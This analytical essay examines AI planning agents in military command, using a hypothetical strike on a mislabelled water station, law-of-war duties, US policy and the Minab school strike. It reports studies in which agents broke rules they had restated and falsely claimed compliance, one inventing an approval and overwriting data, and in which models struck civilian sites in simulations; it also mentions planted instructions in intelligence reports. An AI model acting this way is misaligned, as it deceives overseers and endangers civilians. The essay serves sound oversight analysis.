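Before acting, a subordinate commonly gives a brief-back, explaining how they plan to carry out the order. Sherman's reply to Grant was an early example. A commander can be fairly confident that an officer who understands the purpose and limits of an order will act on them. This inference is much weaker for an agent, since many of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested restated the rule correctly and then broke it. A commander would learn more by asking the agent for specifics, such as every object the plan would strike and why.

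Reports after the event can be unreliable too. In a sample of violations examined by Lee and colleagues, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B recorded an approval that a finance chief had never given, then presented it as fact in its final report. Other models were more candid, and two never falsely claimed compliance in the runs the researchers judged. But candour would not have been enough at the bridge, because an agent that reported a plan to shell a supply node would be describing its data accurately and the commander would still be misled.

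A lieutenant with doubts about the supply node can ask by radio, but an agent can ask only if its designers have given it a way to do so and its instructions leave room for stopping. The scenarios in *Unfinished-Bench* gave agents no one to ask, and the instruction to finish led to more violations by itself. Among the cases where an agent broke the rule only under persistence, half of the violations came before any automated message had sent it back to work. Phrases that commanders use to encourage soldiers, such as "see it through", may therefore make an agent more likely to break a rule.

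An agent may be more likely to object to a plan if someone asks separately for its objections. Li and colleagues had models judge their own earlier conduct, and seven of the 11 models that had committed violations recognised at least 82% of their own violations as unethical. A commander could ask for that judgement before approving a plan, although a reviewer that works from the same wrong label is likely to miss the water station too.

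Soldiers must also refuse manifestly (obviously) unlawful orders, and Article 33 of the Rome Statute denies the defence of superior orders to anyone who carries one out. In a 2024 thesis summarised in a U.S. Army reading list, Dash Dalrymple warns that delegating decisions to AI could remove the check that human subordinates provide when they refuse. Models do refuse some requests. Drinkall cites Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusal as a proxy for respect for the law. Drinkall considers that test useful but insufficient, since much of war happens in legal grey areas.

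The test also does not address what went wrong at the bridge. The commander never ordered an attack on a water station, so the agent had no unlawful order to refuse. The unlawful attack first appeared in the plan. The artillery crew would be best placed to refuse, but they would receive only coordinates and the words "supply node".

### Whether to treat an agent as a subordinate

Some officers would nonetheless put agents in the chain of command. Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force cyber officer, argues in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that "use" is a verb for tools and that the Pentagon should command its agents as subordinates. He says commanders need to understand their subordinates, give them intent they can act on, and trust them when communications fail, and he thinks they can do all of this with agents.

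In June 2026 a national security memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command". Nichols also argues that respect requires discretion, the choice to follow a rule or break it, and that no mere tool has it. The experiments support him to the extent that agents do break rules they have just written down. But that only shows that an agent needs supervision. A human subordinate has discretion and also answers for how he or she uses it.

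Nichols's practical evidence is the dozens of agents in his basement that search for underpriced computer hardware and keep working within his intent when he is unreachable. He admits that this does not carry over to combat. He would start with small pilot units in intelligence and cyber operations, each with a lawyer who helps set the boundaries before missions, and would exclude physical force.

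He sensibly proposes building trust by certifying agents task by task, because their abilities are so uneven. In one set of tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Commanders usually assume that an officer who can do a hard job can also do an easy one.

Certification would have to be narrow and frequent. Li and colleagues compared nine newer models with their predecessors and found that the violation rate had fallen in five families and risen in four. GPT's rate rose from 6.3% in version 5.1 to 21.2% in version 5.5. Small changes in role also mattered. Models committed violations in 66.7% of runs when they helped prepare a journal article, but in 4.5% when they did nearly the same statistical work for a grant renewal. A commander's good experience with an agent may therefore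 be a poor guide to how its next version will behave, or the same version in a slightly different job.

Another difficulty, Nichols points out, is that agents built on the same model can all fail together, whereas one soldier's bad day leaves a thousand others unaffected. If the agent at the bridge mislabelled the water station because of how its model interprets aerial images of pumping equipment, agents at other headquarters using the same model could be making the same mistake. However, once engineers find the flaw, they can correct it in every copy, which an army can't do with a misconception shared by a thousand lieutenants.

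Nichols concedes that the comparison between an agent and a human subordinate fails on punishment. He accepts that a commander can delegate tasks to an agent but not answerability. A commander can withdraw an agent that fails, but it has no career to lose and, in law, no guilty mind. Nichols would place the share of responsibility that a human subordinate would have borne on the commander who fielded the agent. Spadaro notes that deterrence is also lost, because the threat of punishment deters some soldiers whom training has not reached but does not work on a machine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* defends the demand for someone to punish as part of protecting people from arbitrary state power, even if that demand begins as an emotion.

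The case against calling agents subordinates rests on this same gap, which is also why Asaro would not let commanders delegate authority to a weapon. The international lawyer Marco Sassòli, whom Spadaro quotes, goes further and argues that weapons and people cannot be placed on one scale, because people are subjects of the law, weapons are objects, and only a human combatant can have legal obligations. If he is right, no improvement in an agent's performance will bring it closer to being a subordinate. Both men were writing about weapons, but a planning agent cannot owe a legal duty either.

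The choice of words could also affect how people assign blame. Spadaro mentions a study in which staff at the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. Calling an agent a subordinate might strengthen that tendency. Nichols, by contrast, says his purpose is to ensure that "no human can hide behind what their agents did".

Nichols's concession on answerability brings him closer to Asaro than his title suggests. Whether the law could recognise an agent as a subordinate is a separate question. His comparison of an agent to a subordinate is useful for supervision, since a commander should test, restrict and watch an agent at least as carefully as a newly arrived officer. But it is a poor guide to writing intent, because a commander who thinks of the agent as a subordinate will be tempted to leave out what human subordinates normally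 understand without being told.

### Putting a price on civilian deaths

An obvious repair to the agent's scoring at the bridge is to subtract a penalty, *w*, for each expected civilian death. Assuming the agent has the right estimates of those deaths, the scores become:

- Plan A: 82 − 30*w*
- Plan B: 68 − 2*w*

Plan B wins only if 68 − 2*w* is greater than 82 − 30*w*, which means *w* must be greater than 0.5. At 0.5, both plans score 67. Each friendly casualty subtracts two points, so at a penalty of 0.5 four civilian deaths count the same as one friendly casualty. If the designer had chosen 0.4, the score would have included civilians, but the shells would still have gone to the water station.

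A higher penalty does not solve the problem. With *w* set to 1, Plan B leads by 66 to 52. But if its expected friendly casualties rose from six to 14, its score would fall to 50 and Plan A would lead again. Under any fixed penalty, a plan that includes the attack will score higher if it saves enough friendly lives, whereas the rule of distinction forbids directing an attack at a civilian object whatever the attacker stands to gain.

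A penalty for civilian deaths could help an agent rank lawful plans, but it should not determine which plans are lawful. The rule of proportionality does involve weighing some civilian deaths against military advantage, though it applies only to lawful targets and sets no fixed ratio between the two.

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about training. They want agents to treat legal and ethical requirements as limits on which strategies are available, not as penalties to trade against reward. For the bridge, a hard constraint would remove any plan that attacks a civilian object, and only the remaining plans would be scored.

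Both repairs depend on somebody labeling the target correctly. The constraint would have allowed Plan A because the agent's data listed the target as a supply node, not a civilian object. A penalty could also fail, because an agent that estimates deaths from the type of target would predict few at a supply node.

### The intent rewritten

A version for the agent might read:

> Seize the bridge intact so that the brigade can cross this morning. Aim for 0600, with as few friendly casualties as the limits below allow. Civilians nearby must still have water, power and medical care afterwards. Propose attacks only on objects that an intelligence officer has confirmed as military objectives, and treat everything else as civilian, whatever its label. Do not relax these limits to save time, improve the chance of success or protect friendly lives. For each plan, list every object it would strike,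 the evidence for its label and the civilian deaths you expect. If no plan meets the limits by 0600, stop, tell me, and show me which plans a later time would allow.

It is longer than the original but still a single paragraph. The purpose lets the agent plan an alternative, such as another crossing, if the bridge can't be taken. The limits are in the intent itself, where the agents in *Unfinished-Bench* were far more likely to respect them. The last sentence gives the agent an acceptable way to fail.

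The wording about labels matters most because the agent's own classification no longer counts as permission to attack. An object is treated as civilian until a person has confirmed otherwise. Additional Protocol I contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when there is doubt about their military use. The intelligence officer could also be wrong about the water station, but would have looked at the evidence and could be asked to explain the decision.

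Better wording will not make the agent reliable. Some of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested broke rules that the user had stated directly. Softening "by 0600" to "aim for 0600" may help only a little. In Li and colleagues' paired scenarios, 50 pairs produced a violation only when the agent was ordered to reach the target, but 30 produced one only under the gentler wording.

If the intelligence officer recognises the water station, Plan A is ruled out and the commander is left with Plan B. Someone must still judge whether Plan B's two expected civilian deaths are proportionate. Plan B is also less likely to succeed than Plan A and is expected to result in two more friendly casualties, so the commander has to accept those drawbacks or give up the 0600 deadline.

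## Setting limits, authority and records before an agent is given a mission

The rewritten intent protects the water station only while it governs what the agent does. A staff officer could enter a looser version an hour later, the agent could revise its plan while the commander was out of contact, or a contractor could replace the model overnight. Armies handle these matters for human subordinates through rank, standing orders and training records. A headquarters that uses an agent has to write its own rules, or an investigator may never learn who made which decision.

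### Who may task the agent

Only one person at a time should be able to give the agent its mission or change its limits. The Army's shared-map interface for several levels of leaders is convenient, but it can cause problems when two of them want different things. Suppose a major who is worried about the deadline marks the area around the water station as open to artillery. If the agent gives every mark on the map equal authority, the major has overruled the commander, and neither may realise it. Without a list of authorised users and a record of who entered each instruction, an investigator couldn't show whose orders the agent was following or know which superior's conduct to examine.

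Instructions can also arrive by accident or through an attack. A planner that reads intelligence reports may treat a sentence in one of them as a command, and an enemy who knows this can plant such a sentence. The planner should therefore treat documents only as information and take orders only from named people. In designs such as *IFPV*, where several agents share the planning, agents constantly assign tasks to other agents. This is workable if every task can be traced back to a person's instruction.

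### Which decisions stay with a person

The rewritten intent already requires an intelligence officer to confirm each target. A commander would probably also want to reserve for a person the judgement on proportionality, any relaxation of the limits, and the release of orders to units. Each reserved decision needs to be listed with a named post, because in a large headquarters a rule that only requires "a human" to decide lets everyone assume that somebody else did the checking. If nobody confirmed a target, an investigator can then use the list to see whose job it was, even though every officer might otherwise have truthfully denied responsibility.

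A proposal called "synthesized command" would vary an agent's autonomy by function and by phase of the mission. An agent might rearrange fuel deliveries freely but only suggest targets, and it might lose some of its freedom to reroute units once they met the enemy. This gives finer control than a single setting for the whole agent, and it preserves speed where mistakes do little harm.

The functions overlap, however. A fuel convoy that the agent reroutes past the water station may need artillery to protect it there. Phases are also hard to identify during a battle, so somebody would have to declare each new phase and record the time. Otherwise an investigator could not tell how much authority the agent had when it made a particular change.

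### When a revised plan needs fresh approval

Suppose the agent's score includes a penalty for civilian deaths and the commander has approved Plan B. If the fighting goes badly, Plan B's expected friendly casualties could rise until Plan A scores higher again. An agent allowed to keep the best-scoring plan in force would switch to Plan A, and the guns would fire on the water station under the commander's approval of Plan B.

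Requiring a new decision for every change would prevent this, but it would also bury the commander in requests, most of them about trucks. It makes more sense to agree beforehand which changes cancel an approval:

- a new object to strike, or a new label on an old one;
- a higher estimate of civilian harm;
- an attack outside the approved area or hours;
- the loss of information that the approval relied on, such as a drone's view of the site.

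The commander also has to decide what units do while a request awaits approval. They could continue with the last approved version of the plan or stop, but stopping halfway across a bridge may be more dangerous than continuing.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt them individually, and whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible for what follows. A rule that the approval lapses when the formation breaks up would settle whether the swarm may hunt the tanks individually. Without such a rule, an investigator might be able to prove that the commander approved a plan, but not that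 the approval covered the attack.

### Which model is certified for which missions

An agent may run on a different model after passing its tests, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the new version could be more likely to break rules. A useful certificate would therefore name the exact model version, its standing instructions, tools and data sources. It would also name the missions it covers, because testing an agent on supply routes is a poor way to judge how it would plan an attack in a town. If any of those components changed, the certificate would lapse until someone retested the agent.

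An investigator who doesn't know which version wrote the plan can't establish whether anyone had tested that version, or rerun it to see whether it mislabels the water station again. The headquarters would have to keep a frozen copy, because vendors retire old models. But strict certification would delay the correction of a known labelling fault, because the corrected version would have to be retested first.

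### What to log

For the bridge, a useful log would contain at least the following:

| Entry | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Every version of the intent, with its author and time | Whether the limits were in force when the agent planned |
| Source and date of each target label | Whether "supply node" came from the agent, a person or an old database |
| All plans offered, with scores and revisions | Whether the commander had Plan B available |
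| What the commander's screen displayed | Whether any warning reached the commander |
| Each approval, tied to a numbered version | Whether the approval covered the attack |
| Orders as the units received them | Whether the artillery crew fired on what the commander had approved |
| Model version and settings | Whether the agent was certified for the mission |

The entry for labels may matter most. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that U.S. forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the war in Iran. The school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. Investigators would need to know when someone last checked the label and who could have seen how old it was, whether or not software proposed the target.

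Separate software, not the agent, should keep this log, because models in tests have invented an approval and overwritten inconvenient data. The software should take approvals directly from the user's login and store them where the agent can't edit them. The agent's written reasoning is also worth saving, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, since an agent can write out a rule and then break it.

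### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon already applies some of these ideas to weapons. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The design of both must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive does not define.

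Weapons under the directive must complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off or get further input from the operator. Relevant personnel must be able to audit the technology and data sources. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. A modified weapon needs senior review again if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings have changed enough to put it outside the earlier approval. Later changes also require testing. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review.

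Nearly all of this could be useful for a planning agent, but the directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". At the bridge, an agent drafts the plan, a commander approves it and a crew fires the guns. The agent isn't a weapon system, and if the shells are ordinary ones, the directive also excludes them as unguided munitions.

Just Security considers it unclear where agents that propose courses of action fall in the Pentagon's scheme. The exclusion seems clear for a stand-alone planner. It is less clear for a planner connected to a particular weapon, because the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets. Even then, the weapon would not need senior review as long as operators selected the targets.

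The law still applies to AI planners that the directive does not cover. A defence official told NOTUS that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. The official also said that under the directive a human has always been in the loop. However, the 2023 text does not require this, and it allows approval of weapons that choose and attack targets without further human input.

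### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Secretary of War had 90 days, until 3 September. As of early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Pentagon may have revised its rules without publishing them, and the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

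NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control pass. Software is not an individual in any ordinary sense, so under this definition an AI agent cannot be a link in the chain. Nichols cites the memorandum's requirement that AI systems respect the chain of command, which an agent can presumably do only by taking its orders from someone in it.

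The accountability clause covers less than public descriptions of it suggest. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability", and Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes accountability for AI use as lying within the military chain of command. The clause makes commanders and agency heads accountable for a short list of obligations. They must not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance, and they must respect civil liberties and Americans' privacy. The list does not include harm to civilians at a foreign water station. Another clause requires AI systems to comply with applicable law, which should include the law of war, but it names no commander who answers for a breach. Commanders still have their existing duties under the law of war.

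The memorandum helps more with certification. It requires the government to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without federal knowledge and approval, which would stop a vendor from quietly replacing a planner's model. But it also requires agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors quickly, so there will be more versions to test.

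A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the pace. He argued that a hasty update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that host countries might then withdraw American access to bases. This, he argued, would give adversaries a reason to provoke such incidents by manipulating poorly tested systems. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which advise but do not themselves use force and are outside the directive's scope. He told NOTUS the following week that he had received no reply.

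Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the military would put reliability first in its weapons and that the directive was written to adapt to new technology. That expectation is reasonable for missiles, whose failures are obvious, but an AI planner's errors can be mistaken for a commander's bad decisions, so there may be less pressure to fix them.

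### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would write the directive's review process into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Systems would have to keep records of target selection data and logic. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems worked as expected, although the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

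The draft borrows from Senator Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as autonomous weapons, so its record-keeping rule would probably apply to an AI planner. The records would have to include operators' actions and be good enough for a review after an attack. But certification would apply only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

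Kelly would also set up a central repository of incidents, including cases in which an AI system chose a target against the commander's intent but nobody attacked it. If the intelligence officer caught the error at the water station, other headquarters using the same model could still learn of it. The repository would follow the example of aviation safety reporting, which often gets candid reports by protecting the people who file them. Because of that protection, it may be more useful for correcting a faulty model than for prosecuting anyone.

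The scope of the Senate's rule on human judgement is uncertain. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes a ban on using AI to apply lethal force without human judgement, while NOTUS describes the ban as covering the planning of attacks. Only NOTUS's description would clearly include planning agents.

The House draft explicitly covers AI systems used in operational planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes its provision for guidelines on systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. However, the Pentagon would write those guidelines itself, and Liang finds the House bill less specific and more deferential to the department overall.

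None of this was law by early December. A Senate vote to open debate failed in July with 50 in favour and 46 against, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The full House had passed its bill by mid-October, but Cooper and Burke's comparison that month, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), still used the Senate committee's text. The Senate draft would also speed up adoption of agentic AI by directing the Pentagon to prepare for it "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

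The Pentagon is setting up a new headquarters for drones, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for reaching initial operational capability. The command needs legislation, but the secretary could delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission covers unmanned systems and does not mention planning software, so another organization might be responsible for certifying a planner that assigned targets to the command's drones.

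### Positions outside the United States

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, covers defence AI in general, so it applies to a planning agent regardless of the dispute over what counts as a weapon. It requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. NATO's principles of responsible use, adopted in 2021, are similarly broad and include accountability and traceability, but they do not specify when an approval lapses or what a log must contain.

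The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that decision-support tools should assist human judgement without replacing it. It has also warned that AI-supported decisions can move too fast for people to assess what the software recommends. On that view, a list of decisions reserved for named people is of little use unless those people have time to make them.

The UN talks have focused on weapons. A group of government experts has discussed them for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and in 2023 the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding treaty by 2026. Just Security notes that draft text was still under discussion in 2025, and states disagreed on how to define a lethal autonomous weapon. A treaty banning such weapons might not apply at the bridge, where a commander approves the plan and a crew fires the guns.

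## Checking and approving a plan that an agent designed

A commander who approves an agent's plan already has legal duties, whatever the treaty talks produce. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions required of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify targets and limit civilian harm. When several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must select the one that endangers civilians least. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

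The United States and Iran have signed the Protocol but not ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards these duties as customary law, which would bind both countries anyway. The Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

### Who plans and who decides

The person who approves the plan decides upon the attack, even if approval takes one click. It is harder to say who planned it. In an ordinary headquarters, a major plans the attack and a colonel approves it. Article 57 applies to both, so each has a duty to verify the target. An agent cannot owe a legal duty, so if it does the major's work and nobody takes over the major's checks, only the colonel's check remains.

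The phrase "those who plan" has always covered more than senior officers, which some governments disliked. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it accepted these duties only for commanders at battalion or group level and above, a reservation that would have been pointless if the text reached only senior officers. It dropped the reservation in 2005. On a natural reading, staff who give an agent its mission, choose its data, set its limits and pick which of its options go forward are still planning an attack. A programmer who set the agent's scoring years earlier, with no particular attack in view, probably isn't. A contractor who sits in the headquarters and adjusts the scoring for that night's operation is much harder to classify.

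### How much checking the law expects

States commonly understand "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible, considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A company under fire can check less than a headquarters that plans days ahead. Software can compare two satellite images in moments, making feasible a check that once took an analyst all morning, but it can also propose more targets than the staff have time to examine. If a headquarters runs short of time because it strikes faster than it can verify targets, that shortage is a poor excuse for inadequate checks unless the enemy forced the pace.

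Courts judge the decision on the information the commander had at the time, under a principle called the Rendulic rule. In the autumn of 1944 General Lothar Rendulic's army was retreating through northern Norway, and he ordered the destruction of homes and other property in Finnmark so that pursuing Soviet troops couldn't use them. The pursuit he expected never came in strength. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted that the destruction might well look unnecessary in retrospect. It convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him on this charge, because the situation as it appeared to him could honestly have led him to think the destruction was necessary.

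The rule protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but not one who chose not to look. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. That information can include things the commander never read. If a commander could have found out how old a target's label was in two clicks from the approval button, but didn't check, they will find it hard to argue that the information was unavailable.

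Commanders have nonetheless escaped blame when they relied on wrong information from others. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the target, believing that the building was a Yugoslav supply directorate, and military databases still showed the embassy at its old address. A committee reporting to the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor advised against assigning responsibility to the aircrew. It also considered pursuing senior leaders inappropriate, because officials of another agency had given them the wrong information.

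A commander who trusted a planning agent might cite that case. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the military could question the CIA officials responsible for the target and the agency could discipline them. It dismissed one and reprimanded six others. Nobody can be questioned or disciplined in the same way over a label an agent assigned, unless a person confirmed it.

### Reviewing the plan

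A reviewer should start with the list of objects the plan would strike rather than the agent's overview, which the agent wrote to justify the plan. For each object, the reviewer needs to know what it is, where its label came from and when somebody last looked at the site. A label that an analyst confirmed ten years ago is evidence only of what stood there then. A second source helps only if it is independent, and two databases that copied the same old record count as one.

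The reviewer next has to test proportionality for each attack. A single casualty figure for the whole plan can hide an excessive attack among several lawful ones. Plan B in the bridge example was expected to kill two civilians. If both would die in one artillery strike that gains the force only a few minutes, that strike could be excessive even though the plan's total is low. Several states, including Britain, hold that the advantage to consider is the one expected from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts of it. A reviewer may therefore consider how strikes support one another, but treating an entire operation as one attack would stretch that understanding.

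Armed forces have sometimes tied the rank of the approver to the expected number of civilian deaths. Drinkall cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike expected to kill 35 civilians could go to the Secretary of Defense for approval. A threshold like this also depends on the site being labelled correctly. If a mislabelled site gets a low estimate, the plan won't reach the senior approver who might have asked about the site.

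The reviewer then has to look for options the agent discarded. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that letting a machine select the options narrows a commander's choice before human review begins. They offer no measurements, but an agent could, for example, generate hundreds of plans and show only the top three, ranked by a score that leaves out civilian harm. The reviewer can ask for the plan with the lowest expected civilian harm, whatever its score, and find out why it ranked lower. Article 57 requires commanders to choose the least harmful way of gaining a similar advantage, which they can't do if they never see that option.

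Last, the reviewer should write down the reasons for approval before the attack begins. A few lines for each strike are enough to record the evidence for the target, the expected harm, the advantage sought and the alternative rejected. Annett and Giordano propose auditable decision logs and compulsory human checkpoints once a situation escalates past a set threshold. Such a log can prove that somebody pressed "approve" at a checkpoint, and written reasons would also give an investigator some idea of whether that person had checked anything.

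### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

These checks depend on reviewers noticing errors, but psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Some students with the aid also followed its bad advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

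Professional experience did not solve the problem. In a related experiment with airline pilots, published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues displayed a false engine-fire message while the other instruments looked normal. The pilots who saw it shut down the engine, and many later remembered confirming signs that had not been there. This is a good reason to have reviewers write down their evidence at the time, because an officer questioned months after a strike may sincerely remember a check that never happened.

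*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to the use of force. The researchers first showed participants pictures of the damage that drone strikes do to civilians, including children, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a quick series of images marked as enemies or civilians, and had to decide from memory whether to fire a drone's missile at one of them. After each decision a robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their first judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, which is chance level.

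Many participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study deferred to the machine even though they had committed to a judgement before seeing its recommendation, a safeguard often suggested for reviewers. Recording that first judgement would still be worthwhile, because it would at least show an investigator that the officer had initially disagreed with the agent.

Training may help, though a little of it could make things worse. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew most. A short familiarisation course might therefore leave officers with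 the level of knowledge at which automation bias is strongest.

None of these experiments tested serving officers who had a staff, several hours and a full course of action to examine. Participants who decide from a half-remembered image have nothing to check the machine's output against, whereas an officer can open the imagery, so the results are probably a better guide to hurried approvals than to careful ones. The military has had bad experiences with hurried approvals. In 2003 American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained their crews to trust the software.

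### How often models propose unlawful targets

How much reviewers have to catch depends partly on how often agents propose unlawful attacks. In the main public test, Drinkall's, every model struck civilian sites in some of its simulated conflicts. Each model ran ten simulations set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East. Drinkall scored ten of the available actions. Five were strikes on civilian sites, which Drinkall treats as crossing a red line. The other five were strikes on sites with both civilian and military uses, such as power stations. Such strikes can be lawful but require a judgement on proportionality.

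Drinkall assigned each type of site an expected number of deaths by averaging the deaths in three real attacks from the past ten years. A strike on a bridge carrying supplies counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. Drinkall offers these figures only for comparing models, because they ignore population density, time of day and warnings, and each average uses only three cases. By this measure, strikes on civilian or dual-use sites averaged 28.4 expected deaths for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model also means choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept, which seems right for the models tested.

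The list of actions given to the models in the test identified the hospital as a hospital. This makes the results alarming as evidence of what models will choose, but a reviewer could catch such a strike by reading the target list. The reviewer would miss a hospital listed as a barracks. The test did not measure how often models mislabel targets or repeat someone else's wrong label, which is more dangerous for a commander who relies on human review.

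### The strike on the Minab school

The mistaken strike described earlier took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 boys and girls, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other reports put the total as high as 175.

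The school had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian military base. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* cites the Pentagon's preliminary finding that a fence had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so the label was about ten years out of date. U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, apparently failed to validate the agency's data.

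The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site years before the strike, but the note was lost among systems that did not exchange data. Evidence also existed outside the government. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, public information showed a school there, and satellite images revealed new walls and a separate entrance.

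The targeting software was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite and drone imagery, intercepted signals, databases and other sources on one map. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models mark possible targets, and a user can choose one, compare the available aircraft or missiles and order the strike without leaving the program. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also generated courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions, which makes it a planning system as well as a source of targets.

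Maven helped U.S. forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before. That rate, one target every 86 seconds, doesn't measure how long people spent reviewing each target, because they can review targets in parallel and planners may have examined many of them before the war. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days.

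In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Not all of those 2,000 were checking targets, but a cell with one per cent of the staff has far fewer people who might remember that a building has become a school. CSIS believes the system can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. The exercises support the claim about speed but are much weaker evidence of accuracy. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven's AI has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

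Analysts could have checked the targets more carefully while still using the software. Spending ten minutes comparing old and new images of each of 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for a team of 20. Some sites would have needed longer, and analysts with the right skills may have been scarce. But for fixed buildings on a list drawn up before the war, a check on this scale seems to have been feasible. Two weeks after the strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made a similar legal argument, that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

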